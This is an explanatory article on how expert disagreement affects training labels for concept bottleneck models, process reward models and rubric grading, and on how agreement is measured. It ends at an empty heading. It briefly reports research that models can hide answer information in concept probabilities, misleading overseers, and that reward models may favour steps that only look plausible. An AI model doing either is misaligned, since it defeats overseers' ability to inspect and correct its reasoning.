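# Human Oversight When Experts Disagree About Intermediate Concepts and Reasoning Steps

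## How labels on concepts and reasoning steps supervise a model

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system does and can correct it. Much of that checking happens before anyone uses the system, while developers train it on labels. A label is a judgement that a person, called an annotator, attaches to an example, such as "this X-ray shows severe arthritis" or "this answer is wrong". Training measures the gap between the model's prediction and the label as a number, called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

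In the simplest arrangement, people label only the final answer. Some methods also collect labels on intermediate concepts, the named features or judgements that lie between the input and the final answer, such as "bone spur present" or "this step is valid". An overseer can then examine these intermediate judgements as well as the final answer. Training needs a target for every concept and every step, and developers normally supply exactly one. This assumes a single right answer, although qualified experts who look at the same X-ray or the same line of a proof often give different answers. Methods differ in where they use that target in the training calculation.

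### Concept bottleneck models

A radiologist grading a knee X-ray for osteoarthritis looks for signs such as bone spurs or a narrowed space between the bones. An ordinary neural network predicts the grade from pixels without outputting predictions for these signs. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the signs first. The first part of a concept bottleneck model, $g$, takes the input $x$ and predicts a list of human-named concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The second part, $f$, predicts the answer from that list alone, so $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$.

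Each training example therefore needs an input, an answer $y$ and a value $c_j$ for every concept. For the knees, radiologists had supplied ten graded concepts per X-ray, on top of the overall severity grade. One way to train the model is to fit both parts together by minimising a joint loss, summed over the examples:

$$L = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

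The first term penalises a wrong severity grade and the second penalises wrong concepts, with $\lambda$ setting how much the concepts count. The correct label $c_j$ is a single number per concept per image, so it cannot record a second expert's differing label. Koh and colleagues also trained the two parts separately, with $f$ learning from the recorded concept values instead of the predicted ones. The same $c_j$ is then both the target for $g$ and the input to $f$.

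The design is attractive because it allows intervention, in which a person overwrites a wrong concept and the model recomputes its answer without retraining. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with an animal classifier. Shown a cat, the model gives "carnivore" a probability of 0.9, "two-legged" 0.9 and "claws" 0.8, and predicts a T-Rex with 90% probability. When the user sets "two-legged" to 0, the answer changes to cat.

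On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the values in the dataset. Replacing two concepts cut the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The benefit depends on how closely the predicted concepts match the recorded ones. When they set $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the same data, so that the concepts hardly counted in training, corrections made the final grade slightly less accurate.

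These simulations also depend on who makes the corrections. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work typically treats the person intervening as an "oracle" who is always certain and always right. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle's answers in the knee experiment came mostly from a single radiologist.

### Process supervision

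Language models often solve a problem by writing out their reasoning step by step. A developer can give feedback on such a solution by labeling the final result, which is called outcome supervision, or by labeling each step, which is called process supervision.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows the screen its annotators used, with a school math problem on it. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Suppose a model writes the following solution, with a mistake at the end.

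1. Call the numerator $x$.
2. The denominator is $3x - 7$.
3. So $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$.
4. So $5x = 2(3x-7)$.
5. So $5x = 6x - 14$.
6. So $x = 7$.

Outcome supervision yields a single 0, because 7 is not 14. Process supervision yields 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. (The annotators at OpenAI could also mark a step as neutral.)

A reward model learns from human judgements to score outputs, and developers use its scores to select among another model's outputs or to train that model. A process reward model scores every step. After step $t$ it produces a probability $r_t$ that the step is correct, given the problem and everything written so far. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual training loss, the cross-entropy between that probability and the label $y_t$:

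$$L_t = -\,y_t \log r_t - (1 - y_t)\log(1 - r_t)$$

Suppose a model gives a step a 0.9 probability of being correct. The loss is about 0.11 if the annotator marked the step correct and about 2.30 if the annotator marked it incorrect. In the second case, training pushes the probability down hard. The label therefore determines both the size and the direction of the push for the same prediction.

Annotators often stop at the first mistake. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the standard training objective for this case around one "ground truth" position $j$, the first wrong step. For a solution that contains an error, the quantity to maximise is

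$$\log p(j) = \log(1 - r_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log r_t$$

They stop there because the correctness of a step may become ambiguous once an earlier one has gone wrong. In the example, $j = 6$. A stricter marker might object to step 4, which multiplies through by $3x - 7$ without first ruling out that it is zero. Then $j$ would be 4, the target for step 4 would change from correct to incorrect, and steps 5 and 6 would drop out of the objective.

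Lightman and colleagues rank whole solutions by multiplying the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is right. A six-step solution with 0.97 on each step scores 0.83, but if the last step gets 0.10 instead, the score falls to 0.09. Multiplying slightly disfavours long solutions. Their process reward model ranked 1,860 attempts per problem on a held-out set of competition mathematics problems, and its top-ranked attempt had the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science, with 100 attempts per question, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained with outcome supervision.

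The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller models with identical training data. Process supervision again performed better, but the large process reward model labeled the steps instead of people, so this experiment involved no disagreement between human labelers. An earlier comparison on grade-school arithmetic had found that the two kinds of supervision led to about the same final accuracy. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference in results to the small amount of step-level feedback in the earlier work.

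A computer can often produce outcome labels by checking the answer, which is a large practical advantage. Their known weakness is that a solution can reach the right answer through two errors that cancel out and still earn full marks. Step labels catch that case, but an expert has to assess every line, so developers have looked for ways to avoid this work. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one technique, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step and developers count how often it reaches the right answer. This count measures how promising the step is, not whether the step is valid. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes a verdict on each step but receives reward only for its verdict on the whole solution. Gadetsky and colleagues use neither kind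 of label in training, though they still test the result against annotations that mark the first error in each solution.

Researchers still use human step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a fifth of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of about 800,000 step labels, and adds three outcome-labelled examples for each step-labelled one.

### Preferences and rubric criteria

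Much of what people ask of a language model has neither an answer key nor steps that anyone could mark as valid. For a summary or a piece of advice, developers commonly show an annotator two responses and ask which is better. The reward model gives each response a score $s$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that a person prefers response $u$ to response $v$:

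$$P(u \succ v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(u) - s(v))}}$$

Training minimises $-\log P(u \succ v)$, where $u$ is whichever response the annotator chose, so the order of $u$ and $v$ encodes a single correct label. If the model scores one response at 2 and the other at 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the first response. If another annotator preferred the second, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction. Only the difference between scores matters, so the formula can rank two responses without determining whether either is good. It also doesn't record why the annotator chose a response.

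Rubrics put some of the reasons back. A rubric criterion is one written requirement that a grader marks as met or not met. For a reply to someone who reports chest pain, a rubric might contain "advises emergency care" (5 points), "asks about other symptoms" (3 points) and "avoids naming a definite diagnosis" (2 points). In a simple scheme the score is the share of points earned:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

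where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $m_k$ is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 otherwise. A reply that meets the first and third criteria scores 0.7. Suppose it contains the sentence "let me know if anything else feels wrong". A second grader may count that as asking about other symptoms, and the score rises to 1.0. The label $m_k$ can go straight into the reward in this way, or it can serve as the target $y$ in a cross-entropy loss when developers train a model to do the grading.

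*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models as a way to turn individual human judgements into an evaluator that developers can reuse, and groups them with rubrics and language-model judges. Reuse makes the method cheap, but it also means that one annotator's interpretation of "asks about other symptoms" can affect the scores of many replies that no person reads.

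### What overseers gain from labelled parts

An overseer can learn little from a wrong final answer alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of concept bottleneck models, gives the example of a model that labels a photograph of a living room "bedroom". If the concept list shows "bed" at 0.8 and the room has no bed, the model detected the concept wrongly, and the user can set the value to 0 to get the right answer. If every concept is correct and the answer is still "bedroom", the fault is in the second half of the model, which developers can repair separately.

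Process labels do a similar job during training. Lightman and colleagues observe that most of a model's solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking the step that went wrong teaches the model much more than marking the whole solution wrong. They also argue that step-level reward is safer because it favours reasoning that people have endorsed, while outcome reward favours any reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

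The case for concept models in medicine rests more on trust. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians hesitate to use even accurate melanoma detectors if they cannot check how the detector reached its result. With a concept model, they can check the skin for the streaks the model reports and see whether streaks raise the predicted risk as they should.

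Annotating a task with $m$ concepts costs $m$ times as much as annotating it with one, so researchers reuse a handful of datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues mark eight of the ten most common ones as containing subjective concepts. The visible concepts and steps can also mislead overseers. Havasi and colleagues show that a model can encode information about the answer in small shifts in its concept probabilities, so that "fur: 0.8" no longer reflects only the presence of fur. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process reward models may similarly come to reward steps that merely look plausible. All the benefits of these labels depend on someone knowing the right value for each concept or step, so an overseer cannot locate a fault in step 4 if competent people disagree about whether step 4 is faulty.

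### Two radiologists and one knee

Koh and colleagues used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed patients who had knee arthritis or were at risk of it. Two expert radiologists might grade the narrowing of the joint space in the same X-ray differently, one as 1 and the other as 2, but the joint training loss takes only one value for $c_j$.

The study had two radiologists read joint space narrowing and overall severity, and Koh and colleagues give the rules for resolving disagreements in an appendix. Severity was graded from 0 to 4. A third reader graded the knee if the first two disagreed about whether it fell in the range 0–1 or 2–4, or about the direction of change between visits. If the third reading matched either of the first two, it became final. Otherwise, all three readers met to agree on a value. For other disagreements, such as a 2 against a 3, the study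 used the more senior radiologist's reading. The rules for joint space narrowing were similar, and disagreement about the direction of change triggered a third reading.

This is adjudication backed by seniority, one of four broad options for a team with two conflicting labels. The team could discard the knee, which makes the training data more consistent but removes borderline cases. It could take a vote, though with only two readers that means paying for a third to break the tie. Koh and colleagues used voting in their other experiment, on bird photographs, where annotators disagreed about whether a belly was red or rufous. They took the majority label across all training photographs of a species and applied it to every bird of that species. Finally, the team could keep both readings. Under the squared-error loss that Koh and colleagues used for the knees, a model trained on both a 1 and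 a 2 for the same image does best by predicting 1.5, a grade that neither radiologist gave.

For eight of the ten knee concepts, including all those that describe bone spurs, the dataset contains only one radiologist's reading, so readings cannot be compared.

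## Measuring disagreement and finding its causes

Before choosing a rule to merge two experts' readings of the same images, a developer can measure how often the readings differ. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. If two doctors check 100 X-rays for a fracture and give the same answer on 90, their raw agreement is 0.90.

Part of that figure may come from chance. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives the example of a 19,000-word text in which about 200 words report the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who picked entirely different sets of 200 words would still agree on 98% of the text.

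### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects the raw agreement of two annotators for matches that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. We find $A_e$ by multiplying the rates at which the two annotators use each label, then adding the products. If each doctor marks a fracture in 10 of the 100 X-rays, by chance they would both mark "present" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both mark "absent" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so $A_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If each doctor marks a fracture in 50 X-rays, $A_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

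| X-rays each doctor marks "present" | Both say present | Both say absent | Doctors differ | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The gap arises because, when fractures are rare, the second doctor confirms only 5 of the 10 that the first doctor found, but when they are common, the second doctor confirms 45 of 50. Artstein and Poesio (2008) show algebraically in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that kappa for a rare label is close to the share of one doctor's findings that the other confirms. Some statisticians call it a paradox that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high, but Artstein and Poesio defend the low value because two doctors who marked nearly everything "absent" would agree very often even if neither could recognise a fracture. The kappas of a rare concept and a common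 one are hard to compare without the counts.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs who agree, so a 2–1 split among three annotators counts as one agreeing pair out of three. It estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses a separate rate for each annotator. Suppose one doctor marks 15 fractures and the other 5, and they again match on 90 X-rays. Cohen's kappa is 0.46 and Fleiss' is 0.44, because Cohen's formula gives a lower chance agreement when two annotators label at different rates. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled calculation when a developer wants to know whether other annotators would reproduce the labels, but add that the choice rarely changes the value much.

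Both kappas count every disagreement as equally serious, which suits "present" and "absent" but not the grades on a severity scale. Krippendorff's alpha lets the developer set a distance between labels:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two labels in the whole pool. Suppose two radiologists grade four knees and agree on three, with grades of 0, 2 and 3. On the fourth, the first radiologist gives a 1 and the second a 2. With squared differences as the distance, alpha is 0.91. If the second radiologist had given a 3 instead, alpha would be 0.70, while Fleiss' kappa is 0.65 in both cases. Alpha can also be calculated when annotators skip some items. For plain categories, where the distance is either 0 or 1, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

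There is no settled threshold for adequate agreement, and Artstein and Poesio call choosing one "little more than a black art". Many medical researchers use a scale from 1977 on which anything between 0.4 and 0.6 is "moderate", which would include the doctors' 0.44. Computational linguists mostly follow Krippendorff's stricter convention, which requires 0.8 for good reliability and at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

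### What a single coefficient hides

Neither coefficient, 0.44 or 0.80, shows which doctor is right about the ten disputed X-rays, or whether both are wrong about some of the other 90. Two annotators with the same training can make the same mistakes and agree perfectly. The coefficients also don't show whether the disputed X-rays have something in common, such as poor exposure, or whether either doctor would give the same labels a week later.

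Annotators can have high overall agreement but hardly agree on part of the task. Artstein describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for replies in which the character tried to answer the question. It was only 0.097, close to chance, for replies in which the character changed the subject, and these made up about half of the data. Overall agreement was high because the annotators could tell evasive replies from good direct answers, but they could not reliably say which evasive replies were better than others. Artstein compares this to people guessing the weights of elephants and mice, who would agree closely across the two species but might have no idea which of two mice is heavier.

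For concept labels, a developer needs to measure agreement separately for each concept, and ideally for easy and difficult images too. Average agreement over ten knee concepts could look respectable even if the labels for one of them were close to guesswork.

### Where disagreement comes from

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that disagreement often carries information about the material, which developers lose when they treat disagreement as error. They asked crowd workers and medical experts which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expresses between two medical terms. They trace disagreement to the three parts of any act of interpretation, which in this task are the sentence, the relations available to choose from and the reader.

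Annotators sometimes disagree because the item itself is unclear. All the annotators chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over another sentence, which says that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. This sentence only implies that antibiotics treat typhus.

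In other cases the definition is unclear. One example sentence was about patients with severe kidney failure who showed signs of a particular disease after receiving gadolinium agents, which are contrast dyes for scans. Some annotators labeled the relation "causes" and others "side effect". The two relations have different definitions, but Aroyo and Welty found that neither experts nor lay readers could tell which one a sentence expressed. When a definition is unclear, annotators split between the same two labels across many items, whereas an ambiguous sentence divides them only on that sentence.

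Annotators also differ in lasting ways. The medical experts marked a causal relation between haemophilia and a joint disease in a sentence that mentioned only a "relationship" between them, because they knew the causal link was real. Crowd workers read the sentence literally and marked no relation. The experts' knowledge made them worse at the task as Aroyo and Welty had set it, though it might have helped on a different task. In a smaller example from Artstein, five annotators judged computer-generated sentences. Alpha for individual pairs of annotators ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, and most of the lowest-scoring pairs included the same annotator. This pattern is a reason to check that annotator's labels, but it does not prove them wrong.

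Finally, one annotator may label the same item differently on two occasions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

These causes interact. Xu and Jurgens point out that the same text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. They also distinguish systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation, which it could not.

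The book *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, sorts the variation in professional judgement in another way. Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, gives the example of a tough judge and a lenient one. Pattern noise is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases. A radiologist might be stricter than a colleague about faint bone spurs but more relaxed about blurred images, and have the same average overall. Occasion noise is variation within one person's judgements. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

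The noise categories describe where variation appears in the data but not why. A vague rubric criterion, for example, produces level noise if one physician always reads it strictly, and pattern noise if physicians interpret it differently from one response to the next.

### Disagreement that better instructions can remove

Disagreement is reducible if more information or clearer instructions would remove it, and irreducible otherwise. Nobody can tell which kind a disagreement is from the conflicting labels alone, so the usual approach is to improve the instructions and see how much disagreement remains.

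*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which at least two experts label the same 40 to 50 documents without seeing each other's answers. They calculate kappa, discuss the conflicts, rewrite the definitions that caused them and label again. Two rounds are usually enough. The paper also recommends an "I don't know" label, so that nobody has to force an ambiguous document into a category.

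Clearer instructions remove much more disagreement in some tasks than in others. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten professional annotators try out the guidelines for seven tasks, then revised the guidelines to answer the annotators' questions. Five annotators then independently labeled each of 1,500 items per task. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories, but only 0.39 for a yes-or-no judgement about the privacy of medical information. Ke and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement reflects genuine difficulty. It could also include annotators' inconsistency with themselves, which cannot be measured from five independent labels per item.

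Higher agreement after a revision is also weak evidence of better labels. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because they forced annotators to make choices they did not believe in. One guideline required annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington on the basis of a sentence about her leaving it. The annotators would agree, but a model trained on their labels would consistently learn the wrong answer.

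### Physicians grading HealthBench responses

The most detailed attempt to measure how much each source contributes to expert disagreement on rubric criteria uses HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's response meets one of 34 criteria. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, response and criterion, and nearly all cases had two graders. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

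Borgohain and Mariathas split each label into an overall average, an effect of the physician, an effect of the criterion and a remainder:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

Physician identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving a remainder of 81.8%.

The physician share measures only level noise, meaning a physician's steady strictness or leniency. A share of this size means that a typical physician marks "met" about 7 percentage points more or less often than average. Two physicians with identical averages can still disagree about many individual cases, and that disagreement is counted in the remainder. Removing unusual graders would therefore reduce disagreement very little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

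They interpret the 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but their equation has no term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between responses. For example, if two physicians both pass one response and both fail another on the same criterion, the labels vary even though the physicians agree.

The published totals allow a rough correction. With 77% of labels marked "met", two random labels from the whole dataset would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. Two physicians grading the same case differed about 22.5% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that disagreement makes up about 64% of the variance, including the 2.4% due to leniency. About a fifth of the total variance would then come from differences between responses that the physicians saw the same way. The same figures give a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.36. This low agreement also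 limits how well any automated grader can match the physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict which cases physicians disagree on. The criterion affects whether a response passes, but it explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement. Differences between medical specialties were small, and no two specialties differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Physicians who graded within their own specialty disagreed as often as others, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received, so they could have missed a real effect. A classifier that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than guessing.

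Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing. In a separate group process, physicians had tagged 8,526 cases by the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, an odds ratio of 2.55. Where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, an odds ratio of 1.01 relative to cases with no uncertainty. In a second set of tags, they disagreed on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough.

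### How far the HealthBench result goes

The uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas infer that most disagreement would remain even if the conversations contained all the missing information. They are probably right, but the 3.4% figure understates the possible gain. A developer who knows that a case has a 28% chance of splitting two physicians will still find it very hard to predict whether a particular pair will disagree, so the explained variance has to be low. The number of disputed cases is a more useful measure. If the physicians had disagreed on 13.2% of the underspecified cases instead of 28.0%, the total number of disputed cases would have fallen by about 500 from roughly 1,640, or 31%.

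This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the whole difference. The data cannot establish this, because nobody added the missing details and asked physicians to grade the cases again. Physicians may also have applied different criteria to the conversations being compared. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for criteria about seeking context, and Borgohain and Mariathas report no adjustment for these differences when comparing tags.

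The result for medical ambiguity also supports only a narrow conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The physicians were also grading responses, not answering the medical questions themselves. Two physicians could agree that a question has no settled answer and that a response says so clearly, yet treat the patient differently. The finding therefore gives little reason to expect experts to agree when they label an ambiguous X-ray directly.

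The data are also limited because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Two randomly chosen graders will split 18% of the time if one physician in ten would dissent from the majority view of a response, and 50% of the time if the profession is evenly divided. A single 1–1 split therefore cannot show whether the label is contested among physicians or one grader holds an unusual view. Agreement is also ambiguous, because two graders would still agree 58% of the time if 30% of physicians dissented.

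### The same expert on two occasions

No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Based on a study of pathologists, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the remainder.

In that study, 49 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 breast biopsy slides and then read them again at least nine months later. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer and 84% of the time for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. For atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, they repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time, so a pathologist was only slightly more consistent with their own earlier reading than with a colleague's. In the other categories,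 the gap was 3 to 7 percentage points. Much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists may therefore come from each pathologist's own inconsistency.

Other tasks produce much steadier readings. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists learned to estimate the share of tumour cells that carry a protein called PD-L1, a measurement that helps doctors choose a treatment. They scored the same 15 samples on two days. Their two readings fell on the same side of a 1% cut-off 95.9% of the time (kappa 0.87) and of a 50% cut-off 91.4% of the time (kappa 0.83). These pathologists had just practised one narrow measurement and may have remembered some samples from the first day, whereas the breast pathologists had at least nine months to forget the slides and perhaps to change their standards.

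Self-agreement ranged from 53% to 96%, so neither study can supply a figure for physicians who grade chatbot responses. The estimate of 20% to 40% relies on atypia, the category in which pathologists were least consistent. A benchmark developer could measure occasion noise directly by mixing a sample of each physician's old cases into their queue some months later. If physicians often reversed their own labels, a better-written criterion might make them more consistent, but adding information to the conversation would not remove all of the disagreement.

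## How often experts agree on reasoning steps

The HealthBench physicians judged whole responses, but process supervision requires annotators to judge each step of a solution. They have to decide whether the reasoning goes wrong and where, and they agree much less often about where it goes wrong than about whether it does.

### Checking labelers against a key

Lightman and colleagues tested the labelers for PRM800K, their 2023 dataset of step labels, against a key. They marked in advance which steps in 30 test questions a labeler could reasonably call wrong. Applicants then labeled the same questions, and only those who matched the key at least 75% of the time joined the main phase. In that phase, the researchers mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of ten rounds of work. They removed labelers whose results fell too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

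The 75% threshold measures how often labelers agree with the researchers, not with each other. Two labelers who differ from the researchers on separate quarters of the test would disagree with each other on half of it. The test also excludes both careless labelers and careful ones who have a stricter idea of what a solution must spell out.

Lightman and colleagues gave labelers the correct final answer but not a worked solution, to avoid steering them towards one method. In the main phase, labelers rated the steps in order and stopped at the first one they judged wrong.

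### Three to five experts per solution

In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had several experts look for the earliest error in each solution. The solutions were written by 12 language models, and the annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had to pass an exam. Although they only had to check the solutions, the annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

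Three experts labeled each solution. If they differed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three of the five experts agreed. They lost about 30% of the solutions overall and kept 3,400. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the remaining solutions.

| Source of the problems | Solutions labeled correct | Solutions labeled as containing an error |
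|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH (competitions) | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Of the Omni-MATH solutions with an error, 25.6% needed a fourth expert and 26.6% needed a fifth.

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the number of possible answers. Experts who find no error in a solution all give the same label, whereas experts who agree that an Omni-MATH solution contains an error can still choose among eight or nine steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports the two judgements separately in a pilot with 18 solutions to physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but they named the same first wrong step only 43.4% of the time. Their answers were within one step of each other 64.3% of the time. The drop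 is large, though 18 solutions are too few for precise estimates.

### What discarding hides

Every solution that failed ProcessBench's three-vote rule had received at least three different labels, because five votes split between two labels always give one of them at least three. If experts are evenly split between "step 4 is wrong" and "no error", the solution stays in the dataset with whichever label reaches three votes first. In the published data, a label that won by three votes to two looks the same as a unanimous one.

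Discarding also raises the agreement rate among the solutions that remain. The figures in the table, weighted by the number of solutions in each group, imply that the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the retained solutions. Almost none of the discarded solutions can have started with three matching votes, since those votes would normally have kept them in, so the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions labeled. The olympiad problems, where agreement was already lowest, probably lost the largest share of their solutions.

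Discarding makes sense for a test set, which needs reliable answers for grading models. But a developer who collects step labels on new solutions should expect lower agreement than the benchmark's published rates.

### Why later agreement rates are hard to compare

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-BEN*, discarded only about 15% of their solutions to science and logic problems, but their rule was easier to satisfy. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees marked the first error in each solution and wrote down their reasons. If their labels differed, each annotator saw the others' labels and reasons and could concede or object. They could then respond to objections in a second round. The researchers discarded a solution if all three annotators still gave different answers, or if the annotators found no error although the final answer was wrong.

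According to the benchmark's total, the annotators were unanimous on 76.4% of the retained solutions, but the figures for its nine subjects average about 81%. Both figures appear to measure agreement after the discussions, so they aren't comparable with the agreement among ProcessBench's first three votes.

*HARD2VERIFY* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the most intensive procedure. Its 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labeled 1,860 steps in 200 answers to recent olympiad problems. Each answer took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and went through three rounds of review. This procedure is good for catching mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often two experts would have agreed on their own, because a reviewer who checks an existing label is not giving an independent second opinion.

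Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *AgentProcessBench* from 1,000 records of AI agents using search engines and other software tools. Two experts labeled each case and agreed on 89.1% of 8,509 steps, with a kappa of 0.767. But the experts had also seen labels from three language models, which Fan and colleagues added because annotators in pilot studies had been less consistent on the more complex tasks.

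The final labels match the models' labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign of independent judgement. The experts did often overrule the models, but the match rate doesn't measure how often they would have agreed with each other without the models' suggestions. Two experts who read the same suggestion may both accept it on a step they would have judged differently alone. Measuring this effect would require a comparison group of experts who don't see the suggestions.

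The same doubt applies to *MedPRMBench* (2026), in which two physicians agreed on 84.71% of 5,763 steps of medical reasoning (kappa 0.691). They were reviewing error labels from an automated system and could accept a label by leaving it unchanged. The annotators in Zhao, Yan and colleagues' *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (2026) agreed on where errors occurred over 95% of the time, but the sample contained only cases where two language models had already agreed about every step.

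Measuring agreement per step also gives higher figures than measuring agreement on the first error. Suppose two experts label a ten-step solution in which each step builds on the one before, so both mark the first error and every step after it as wrong. One places the first error at step 6 and the other at step 7. They disagree only about step 6, so their agreement per step is 90%, but their agreement on the first error is zero. This difference in counting could explain much of the gap between AgentProcessBench's 89.1% and the physics pilot's 43.4%.

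Experts who grade whole proofs don't have to agree on where an error is, but they still differ in their grades. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three people with long experience of marking graduate mathematics graded proofs by five language models on 11 graph theory problems. Each model answered every problem twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step, which gave two sets of 55 proofs. The graders scored each proof as 0, 0.5 or 1, then converted their own scores to a pass or a fail.

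Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. The graders passed roughly a quarter of the proofs, so a pair with a kappa of 0.48 disagreed on about 11 of the 55, and a pair with 0.83 disagreed on three or four. One pair scored 0.77 on the first set and 0.48 on the second, so kappa is not a stable measure of how well two graders agree. Nader and colleagues attribute the differences partly to graders setting different thresholds for partial credit.

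### Rules for the steps after an error

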